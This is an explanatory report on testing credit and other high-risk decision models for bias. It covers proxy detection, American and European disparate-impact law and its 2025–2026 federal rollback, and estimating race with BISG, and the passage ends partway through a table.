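# Bias and fairness testing of high-risk AI in finance, healthcare and decisions about children

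## What is tested, and the terms needed to follow it

Bias and fairness testing measures how a decision model's results differ between groups of people, such as men and women or Black and White applicants. Lenders, insurers, hospitals, schools and child-protection agencies use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or an investigation. The testing methods come from statistics, while most of the questions come from anti-discrimination law, which is decades older than the models. Credit is a good place to learn the terms, because American lenders must report their mortgage decisions to the government and economists have studied those records closely.

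### One loan application, from data to decision

When someone applies for a mortgage in the United States, a loan officer enters details from her pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements into a program called an automated underwriting system. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the steps that follow. The most common program belongs to Fannie Mae, the government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders. It uses her application and credit record to consider how long she has borrowed, whether she has paid late, how much of her credit limit she uses, her debts relative to her income, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and her cash reserves, and then produces a recommendation. A human underwriter makes the final decision and may reject a recommended loan, for instance because the applicant's income could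 not be verified, or approve one that was not recommended, for instance because she can explain a flaw in her record.

Inside the program sits a statistical model. Its developers fitted it to past loans, for which they had both the inputs and a target variable, meaning the recorded outcome that they train the model to predict (also called the label). Here the target is whether the borrower fell behind. For a new applicant with inputs X the model yields a score R(X), which ranks her against other applicants by risk. The score alone decides nothing. Somebody has to choose a threshold τ, and *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, gives the rule in its simplest form:

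Ŷ = 1 if R(X) > τ, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means "predicted to repay" and 0 means "predicted to default". A lender that moves τ changes who gets a loan without touching the model.

### Where bias can enter

The records come first, and for some people there are hardly any. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, put the share of American adults with no credit record at 2.7% in December 2020, about 7 million people. A further 9.8% had a record too thin or too stale for a standard scoring model. (An older CFPB figure, 11% without a record in 2010, was too high; the corrected figure for that year is 5.8%.)

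People who do have a credit score may still have an uninformative one. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million consumers to property and demographic data and checked how well a widely used score, at the time of a mortgage application, predicted later default. For rejected applicants, who had no mortgage to default on, they looked at other debts, such as car loans. The score was 7% to 9% less predictive for minority and low-income applicants, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a random borrower who repays above a random defaulter. Changing the algorithm barely narrowed the difference, whether they fitted a separate model for each group or gave the disadvantaged group more weight. Features of the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, accounted for about half of it. In their simulation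 of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise across groups cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half.

Past decisions also shape the data. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that lenders usually know the repayment outcome only for applicants they accepted, while the next model must score everyone who applies. If a lender rejected most applicants from a group, it has little evidence of whether those it rejected would have repaid.

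Even with plentiful data, a model can predict its target very well and still rank people badly for the purpose at hand if the target is the wrong one. Default is easy to record, for example, but a lender may care more about profit. Bhutta and colleagues note that the link between default and profit is unclear in American mortgages, because the government often carries the credit risk and groups differ in how quickly they pay loans off early.

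Inputs can stand in for race, a problem discussed below. The choice of threshold also affects fairness measurements. Suppose many applicants in one group score between 640 and 660 and few in another group do. Lowering the threshold from 660 to 640 changes the gap in approvals between the groups, even though no one's score changes. For this reason, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* treats most fairness measurements as assessments of a model combined with a decision rule.

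Finally, the person who uses the score can introduce bias. Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with similar recorded risk in nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Underwriters were more likely to overrule a favourable recommendation when the applicant belonged to a minority, and more likely to overrule an unfavourable one when the applicant was White. At similar recorded risk, denial rates were 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants and 1 point higher for Hispanic applicants than for White applicants. Some of this difference may be due to prejudice, but it was close to zero at the least strict lenders, which suggests that risk factors missing from the data, such as cash reserves, explain at least part of it.

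### Groups, gaps and errors

The law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected characteristics. The list varies by statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main American law on discrimination in lending, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. It does not cover disability, though many other laws do.

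Disparate treatment, which American lawyers also call intentional discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Its European counterpart, direct discrimination, is wider because a claimant in the European Union need not show intent (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, 2024). Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule effective 21 July 2026, age is the only protected characteristic that an American credit scoring system may use as a variable, and it may not count against an elderly applicant. The CFPB says scoring systems generally avoid disparate treatment, but that it could occur where a person with discretion uses the score.

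A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not it is unlawful. Its size depends on which factors the analyst holds constant. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) examined nearly all American mortgage applications and found large racial gaps in approval and price. Accounting for creditworthiness shrank the gaps, but they remained "economically meaningful". The raw and adjusted gaps are both disparities, but neither shows by itself that a lender broke the law. Whether a neutral rule with unequal effects is unlawful depends on a separate legal test, called disparate impact.

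A high-risk system is an AI system subject to stricter legal duties because of the decisions it affects. Laws differ on which systems qualify.

The remaining terms describe a model's successes and errors. In lending, a "positive" is an approval. The true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would *not* repay. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome in question, here repayment, whatever the lender decides. In other settings, a positive may be unfavorable. When a child-protection agency scores families for risk, a false positive is a family that the agency investigates without cause, so it is worth checking which outcome is counted as positive in a given set of figures.

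### An invented lender

The following figures are invented, and round enough to make later calculations easy. One lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay if given a loan | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and repay | 720 | 450 |
| **Approval rate** | **80%** | **50%** |

The approval rate is the number of approvals divided by the number of applicants. It is 80% in group A (800 of 1,000) and 50% in group B (500 of 1,000). The difference between the two rates, 30 percentage points, is a disparity.

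No real lender has the second row of the table, because nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The table includes it because the argument about fairness depends on it. Fewer people in group B would repay, so some difference in approvals might be expected. But the lender approves as many people as would repay in group A, and fewer than would repay in group B. Whether that is unfair depends on which fairness criterion one applies, and the criteria conflict.

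### Tests, audits and impact assessments

A test is a measurement, such as dividing approvals by applicants, that produces a number but no verdict. An audit is a structured examination that ends in a conclusion. An auditor of the invented lender would check where the 2,000 records came from, whether any applications were missing, how the lender chose its threshold and what its staff did with the scores. The auditor would then compare the findings with a stated standard and say whether the lender met it.

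People use these terms more loosely than the definitions above, and they disagree mainly about independence. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, defines an AI audit as an evaluation against transparent criteria and reserves the word for independent work, which would exclude much of what companies buy. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on their own practice as assessors. They describe second-party assessments, in which a contractor works for the company being examined, as the main way of studying the social effects of AI systems. They also separate a technical bias assessment from a broader assessment of ethical risk, and argue that the two depend on each other. That seems right, because someone has to decide which groups and which harms matter before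 anyone can measure a gap.

An impact assessment is an organisation's forecast of whom a system could harm and how. The organisation writes it before using the system, when there are no approvals to count, and includes its design choices in it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* gives typical questions: why did the developers pick this training data set, and why did they reject the alternatives? An auditor can use this record later, but it cannot replace a test on real decisions because the forecast may be wrong.

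### Why deleting race does not remove the gap

Suppose the invented lender's developers never gave the model an applicant's group. The table could come out exactly the same.

Weerts and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that if the target is associated with group membership, any sufficiently accurate model reproduces the association. In the example, 800 people in group A would repay and 600 in group B, so even a flawless model would approve more people in group A. The second is that the remaining inputs may reveal the group. In a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, for instance, postcode is strongly associated with ethnicity. An input that stands in for a protected characteristic in this way is called a proxy.

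Automated underwriting systems for American mortgages are not allowed to use race, ethnicity, neighbourhood or postcode. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues calculate that the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points if lenders had followed the software's recommendation in every case. On average, Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower than White applicants, lower incomes and higher debts relative to income. Bhutta and colleagues add that these differences may partly result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market.

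Removing the obvious proxies as well is harder than it sounds. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works at the lending company Upstart, lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as inputs that can carry the same information as a protected characteristic. Several harmless-looking inputs may also reveal it together when none does so alone. Even for a single input, the usual check, a correlation with group membership, can miss the problem, because one revealing value is enough for a flexible model to pick out part of a group. Sharma therefore looks at the most revealing value. Let Z = 1 for members of the group and let π be the group's share of all applicants. The test flags an input X if, for some value or range of values,

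P(Z = 1 | X) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

B, the Bayes factor, is how many times more common the value must be among members than among everyone else. For a group that makes up 20% of applicants and B = 19, the bar T is about 83%. A fixed bar of 95% would be simpler, but it would require a B of 19 for a group that is half the population and about 614 for a group that is 3% of it, so it would miss proxies for small minorities. In one of Sharma's simulations, 78% of the people in the most revealing band of an input belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, but the correlation between the input and the group was 0.02.

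Flagged inputs still require judgement. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, the extent to which an input could reveal the trait, from proxy use, the extent to which the model's predictions depend on that input. A photograph reveals skin colour, but not every system that processes photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. The lender also makes a judgement when it sets B. Credit scores differ between racial groups, yet Sharma says the industry has agreed to treat them as acceptable inputs, which is a policy decision rather than a statistical finding.

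*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the effect of deleting the protected characteristic in four policy settings. Deletion reduced the disparity somewhat, but did not remove it, in school crowdfunding and student outcomes, and it also made the student-outcomes models somewhat less accurate. In a housing-safety project it changed nothing. In a project on the mental health of jail inmates, leaving out race made the models slightly less fair on average. Leaving out race can have this effect because a model that uses it may find patterns that hold only within one group, and so make fewer mistakes about that group's members.

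By contrast, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that leaving out protected characteristics worked better than explicit fairness corrections. But the paper used synthetic lending data and warns that real data may contain stronger proxies, so the four real projects and the mortgage records deserve more weight.

Deletion is even harder with language models, because free text has no column for race that a developer could drop. Sharma cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. In American credit law, under the CFPB's 2026 rule, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

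## Disparate impact: the legal test and the dispute over it

A lender can approve far fewer Black applicants than White ones even if its model is never given their race. For more than fifty years, American law has let some people harmed by such results sue even when nobody intended the harm, under a doctrine called disparate impact. The doctrine applies when a neutral rule harms a protected group and either lacks a justification or could be replaced by a less harmful one. Since April 2025 the federal government has tried to end the doctrine, while several states have written it into their own law.

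### The three steps, applied to a loan

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, contains the fullest statutory version of the test. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets out the test's three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), which the women's rights group NWLC wrote for workers affected by the opinion, describes the same steps. The two sides disagree about how hard each step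 should be to satisfy.

The invented lender from the previous section approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose it also refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years, whatever their score. This rule turns away 30 people in group A and 150 in group B whom the lender would otherwise have approved. Without it, approvals would rise to 830 and 650, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18. A claimant who proves this has completed the first step, because she has identified a practice and shown that it causes 12 points of the gap. The approval rates alone would not be enough. The other 18 points might come from differences in income or debt that the lender did not create.

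At the second step, the lender has to justify the rule, perhaps by arguing that people who moved recently default more often. If 90% of the 180 people it turned away would have repaid, the rule achieves nothing, because approved applicants repay at the same rate. If only 70% would have repaid, the lender has a defence. In a real case, both sides would have to estimate these rates.

If the 70% figure is right, the claimant can propose that the lender check whether applicants paid their rent on time. If this test screens out as many defaulters at the same cost and refuses fewer people in group B, a lender that insists on the old rule loses at the third step.

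A claimant can easily identify a written rule about addresses, but a model that combines hundreds of inputs is harder to separate into parts, and she may not know which input caused the harm. Title VII partly addresses this problem in employment cases by letting a claimant challenge the whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

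The Supreme Court first recognized the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

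In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate impact claims harder to bring. An Alaskan salmon cannery had mostly non-White workers on the canning lines and mostly White workers in its other jobs. The Court held that this comparison was not enough to show disparate impact, and that the workers had to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the disparity. It also held that workers had to persuade the court that the practice lacked a business justification. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII and shifted the burden of proving justification to employers, but kept the requirement to identify a specific cause.

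*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned tax credits for low-income housing. A Dallas non-profit argued that the state agency awarded too many credits in Black inner-city areas and too few in White suburbs. By five votes to four, the Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it set limits. Under its "robust causality requirement", a claim based on a disparity fails if the claimant cannot point to a policy that causes it. Defendants must also have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The Court reasoned that without such limits, organisations might adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. In 2016 the trial judge dismissed the Texas claim, partly because the non-profit had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

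### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European and British law treat similar conduct as indirect discrimination. Under section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, a lender discriminates indirectly if a "provision, criterion or practice" that it applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 sets almost the same test and requires the means to be "appropriate and necessary" to achieve the aim.

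The European test differs from the American one mainly in how it treats alternatives. An American claimant has to produce a less harmful alternative at the third step. In Europe, the defendant has to justify the practice, and whether a less harmful method was available is part of deciding if the practice was proportionate. If the invented lender operated in Manchester, it would have to explain why checking rent payments would not have served it as well as the two-year rule.

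Causation is also easier for British claimants to prove. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a test required for promotion less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but did not have to explain why it did. This matters for opaque models, because a claimant may be able to show that a model disadvantages her group before anyone can say which pattern in the data is responsible.

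European Union law is also narrower in that its ban on indirect discrimination in access to goods and services, including loans, covers only race and sex. The directives cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment, although national laws often go further, as the Equality Act does.

### The case against the doctrine

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. In it, he describes disparate impact as a tool of a "pernicious movement" and says that it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC made a much longer argument in August 2026 in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The FTC is the main federal consumer-protection agency and also enforces the Equal Credit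 Opportunity Act against some lenders.

The attorneys general of fourteen states answered the federal campaign in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued on 17 September 2026. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), a civil rights group that welcomed it. The guidance addresses the administration's position as a whole and does not rebut the FTC point by point, so some of the best replies to the FTC come from the case law.

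The FTC's first premise is that Congress never authorised it to bring disparate-impact claims. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act qualifies because it bars conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and Title VII because it bars practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable phrase, and neither does section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices without mentioning discrimination or protected groups. The Commission had used section 5 since 2022 to bring "unfair discrimination" claims against car dealers.

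The attorneys general reply that civil rights laws have long covered both intent and effect, and that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite what Congress passed. They are right about employment and housing. The Supreme Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims over age discrimination at work, in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). But their argument gives little support to disparate-impact claims under section 5. No court ever ruled on the FTC's theory, and in 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected a nearly identical one from the CFPB.

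Credit is the hardest case. Some district courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and federal regulations long cited the Act's legislative history in support. But the FTC points out that no appeals court has agreed and that apparently no court has examined the question under the 2015 test. It also cites Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar who favors such claims but concedes that the reasoning in *Inclusive Communities* does not support them. The FTC therefore has a serious argument about credit, though an appeals court could still reject it. That argument does not show that disparate impact in general lacks a basis in statute.

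The second premise, that the doctrine imposes liability without intent, has been true since *Griggs*. The FTC considers such liability unjust because a finding of discrimination carries the stigma of racism, while group differences may reflect conditions that the defendant did not create. It adds that judges can already recognise false excuses in ordinary cases of intentional discrimination. It also argues that the doctrine has no natural limit, because nearly every policy affects groups differently. Gail Heriot, a law professor whom the FTC quotes, promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and she had not had to pay.

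The attorneys general answer that the law reaches only *unjustified* effects, and that examining effects can expose both disguised intent and unconscious prejudice. Heriot's challenge is less damaging than it looks because it concerns only the first step. If almost every rule produces some disparity, courts must rely mainly on the second and third steps to separate lawful rules from unlawful ones, which is the purpose of those steps. The executive order's "near insurmountable presumption" does not describe the test in *Wards Cove* or *Inclusive Communities*, under which a plaintiff who shows only a disparity loses.

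The FTC makes a better point about practice, citing Alison Somin, a legal commentator, who says that many employers find the business-necessity defence so uncertain that they act as though it gave them no protection. On the other side, intent is a poor guide to the harm a model can do. The people who wrote the invented lender's two-year rule may never have thought about group B, but the rule would still have denied loans to 150 members of that group.

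The third premise is that fear of lawsuits pushes organisations to make decisions by race. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales", because employers have to look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. He argued that if the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government cannot require private companies to do it. The FTC goes further and says that racial balancing is the only reliable protection against a claim.

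The attorneys general reply that removing unjustified barriers benefits everyone and does not pit groups against each other. Title VII also expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and an employer that adopts a quota exposes itself to a claim of disparate treatment, so quotas are a bad defence. Still, an organisation that discovers a disparity can face legal risk whether or not it acts, as the city of New Haven did.

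### When a correction becomes disparate treatment

New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose firefighters for promotion, and White candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit from minority candidates. A group of mostly White firefighters who had done well then sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court held that rejecting the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could avoid liability only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

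The statistical gap did not provide that basis, because it was relevant only to the first step of the test. The city also needed strong evidence that the examinations were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative, but it had no such evidence for either.

The Court left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Once they have announced the criteria and people have competed, they may not discard the results because of the successful candidates' race.

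*Ricci* is an employment case, so it does not directly govern loans, but its logic helps distinguish the ways a lender might respond to a gap. If the invented lender lowered its score threshold only for group B, two applicants with the same score could get different answers because of their group, which is disparate treatment even if the motive is good. Approving some rejected members of group B after the fact has the same flaw. Dropping the two-year rule for all future applicants does not, because the decision would not depend on any applicant's group.

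Developers commonly build several models, measure the disparity each produces, and choose one partly for its smaller gap. The chosen model treats every applicant by the same formula, but its developers looked at group results to choose it. The passage on test design in *Ricci* supports this practice. So does *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Court said that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools and that mere awareness of race does not by itself make that effort unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The Supreme Court has not decided which view applies to choosing between models.

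### A narrower version of the test

The Office of Legal Counsel says Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional only if each step becomes harder for claimants. A practice would count as a business necessity if it were rational, convenient or helpful. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar practices would be presumed to be job related. Claimants would have to prove causation throughout, and any alternative they proposed would have to work just as well at no greater cost. If its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

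By analogy, the hypothetical lender's two-year rule would probably survive a legal challenge, since a link between moving house and default is at least plausible. Most inputs to a credit model probably would too.

The office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It argues that disparate impact should likewise serve only to detect hidden intent. *Griggs* is an obstacle to this reading because the Court imposed liability there despite a finding of no intent. The office replies that the finding was doubtful because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history makes intent likely in *Griggs*, but the Court did not decide the case on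 that ground. It is also hard to see why Congress would have changed the burden of proof in 1991 if it thought any "convenient" practice was a necessity.

### What an order or a rule can change

Executive Order 14281 directs federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement of disparate-impact law. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, it also tells officials to review pending cases and asks the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* adds that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift past consent decrees. The effects extend to old cases. When the FTC announced its policy, it agreed to relax compliance obligations from earlier settlements with two car-dealer groups.

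None of this amends a statute. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not change Title VII or stop workers from suing. The FTC's statement does not bind the public or the agency, and it does not override state law. The states' guidance is not binding either, since it creates no rights beyond existing law. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a court need not accept the CFPB's 2026 rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination.

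An agency can change disparate-impact doctrine much more by rule when the doctrine exists only in regulations. This is the case under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many hospitals and schools. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It assumed without deciding that agencies could issue regulations that also prohibit disparate impact, but held that private individuals could not sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to the agencies.

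On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. It removed the general ban on methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect, along with related wording on the siting of facilities, affirmative action and employment. The department acknowledged that looking at effects can help uncover subtle intentional discrimination, but judged that the legal problems and compliance costs outweighed this benefit. Data on unequal outcomes can still serve as evidence of intent, and the department kept its rule that funding recipients should have racial and ethnic data on the people they serve. The department said it had enforced the old provisions only sporadically since 2001.

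In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) and the Department of Education (2026), which fund most health and education programmes, followed by announcing final rules that ended disparate-impact liability under their Title VI regulations. Like the Justice Department before it, the Education Department skipped the usual public consultation by invoking an exception for rules about grants and benefits. Civil rights and education groups called its use of the exception improper (Education Week, 2026). A court that agreed could set aside the Education Department's rule without ruling on disparate impact itself.

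| Law | Where disparate impact comes from | Who can still bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Statute, since 1991 | Workers; agencies if they choose |
| Fair Housing Act (housing and home loans) | Supreme Court's reading of the statute, 2015 | People harmed; agencies if they choose |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (all credit) | Disputed | Borrowers can try, but a court may find no such claim exists |
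| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Agency regulations | Nobody, where the agency has deleted its provisions |

This table omits state law, which is expanding. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Illinois will ban employment practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect, and that New Jersey and New York adopted disparate-impact measures in late 2025. New Jersey's rules also cover lending, according to Insider NJ, so a borrower there could challenge the two-year rule under state law even if she had no claim under the federal credit statute.

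As a result, companies get conflicting advice about whether to test at all. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes employers unsure whether to keep checking their hiring tools for disparities. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on such checks, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An employer that stops testing would still face private and state claims and would have less evidence to defend itself.

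## Group membership when nobody recorded it

The calculations so far require knowing which applicants belong to group A and which to group B. Outside the mortgage market, American lenders usually do not know. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, explains that Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. There are exceptions, including one for lenders that want to test their own compliance. But for mortgages, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* says that lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must collect and report race, ethnicity and sex.

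Small-business lending is slowly following mortgage lending, where lenders already collect demographic data. Congress ordered the change in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the CFPB issued its latest rule on 1 May 2026. Lenders must start collecting the data on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, and the rule omits the finer racial and ethnic categories of an earlier version.

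In healthcare the obstacles are more practical. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that health plans lack race data on most of their members, because collecting it is expensive and people fear that disclosing it will lead to discrimination.

### Asking, linking or estimating

The best source is usually the person concerned, but many people do not answer. Mortgage applicants may decline to state their race, and *STRATA* (2025) notes that a substantial share of mortgage records lack it as a result. Race was missing more often in records from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to American small businesses during the pandemic. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (2023), Greenwald, Howell and colleagues narrowed those records to 4.8 million early loans, and borrowers had given their race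 in only about 20% of them. If people who answer differ from those who do not, a gap measured among those who answer may not hold for everyone. A person's own answer may also differ from the race a loan officer perceives, which matters when testing for prejudice.

A tester can instead link applicants to another file that contains race, such as the voter register in North Carolina. Greenwald and colleagues linked business owners to their LinkedIn photographs, classified the faces with software and checked the results by hand. Their labels agreed closely with self-reported race where it was available (a correlation of 0.87). But they could label the owners of only 11,190 of the 160,942 firms that had applied for loans through an online marketplace, and business owners with a traceable LinkedIn page are unlikely to be a random sample.

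Estimation covers far more people. For the same firms, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), an algorithm that needs only a name and a location, produced a prediction for 139,759. BISG is the standard method in American lending and health research. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that Colorado's draft framework for testing insurers also provides for estimating race from proxies.

### How BISG works

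BISG combines two facts. Some surnames are more common in one racial group than another, and American neighbourhoods are segregated. Write r for race, s for surname and g for the place where someone lives. Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r, s),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The Census Bureau publishes the first term for common surnames, but nobody publishes the second, which is the chance that a person of a given race *and* surname lives in a given place. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent within a racial group, so that the surname can be dropped from the second term:

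P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r).

In an invented example, an applicant's surname is equally common in groups A and B, so it gives a 50% probability for each. Her neighbourhood holds 0.04% of the country's group A members and 0.01% of its group B members. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002 for group A and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for group B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00025, gives 80% for group A and 20% for group B. If her surname had instead given 20% for group A and 80% for group B, the products would be equal and the result would be 50% each.

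The independence assumption is only roughly true. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of the census category "Asian", which covers people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and other origins. An Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Marriage is another problem, because the surname a woman takes from her husband is a clue to his race rather than hers. According to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), the resulting error in an estimated gap is the product of three quantities: how many women in a group have a husband's surname from another group, how much less likely the method is to place them in their own group, and how far their outcomes differ from those of the group's other women.

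A variant called BIFSG adds the first name f by multiplying by one more term, P(f | r). In the pandemic loan data, its predictions for Black borrowers were slightly better, with a correlation of 0.41 with self-reported race, against 0.37 for BISG. But the usual table has only 4,250 first names, and Greenwald and colleagues found just two of seven distinctively Black names in it. McCartan and colleagues warn that first names can make predictions sharper while making the probabilities less accurate. The surname table is also incomplete, covering about 90% of the population. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) fills the gaps with a language model trained on the listed names, and *$\ell$BISG* (2026) needs only lists of names typical of each group. The list method did as well as ordinary BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina, and it could be useful in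 countries that publish no table of surnames by race.

### From probabilities to a gap

A list of probabilities is not yet a disparity. The tester can assign each person to the likeliest group and compare approval rates as usual. Or she can weight, counting the applicant above as 0.8 of a person in group A and 0.2 of a person in group B. The weighted approval rate for a group is

Σ pᵢYᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is person i's probability of belonging to the group and Yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved her and 0 if not.

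In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use a simple example to show that assigning each person to their most likely racial group can badly distort the measured gap in approval rates. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B. It rejects everyone in a poor neighbourhood, where 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. A tester who knows only where people live would count everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B, and report a gap of 100 points. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group gives the right answer here, because people in the same neighbourhood receive the same decision whatever their race.

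Weighting fails when the groups have different approval rates among people with the same surname and location. The invented lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose its 2,000 applicants all live in one town and have one of two surnames, with 1,000 people sharing each. Group A includes 700 of the people with the first surname and 300 of those with the second. If the lender's approval rates for A and B are the same under both surnames, it approves 710 people with the first surname and 590 with the second. The tester sees only those totals and the 70% and 30% probabilities of belonging to group A.

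| Method | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
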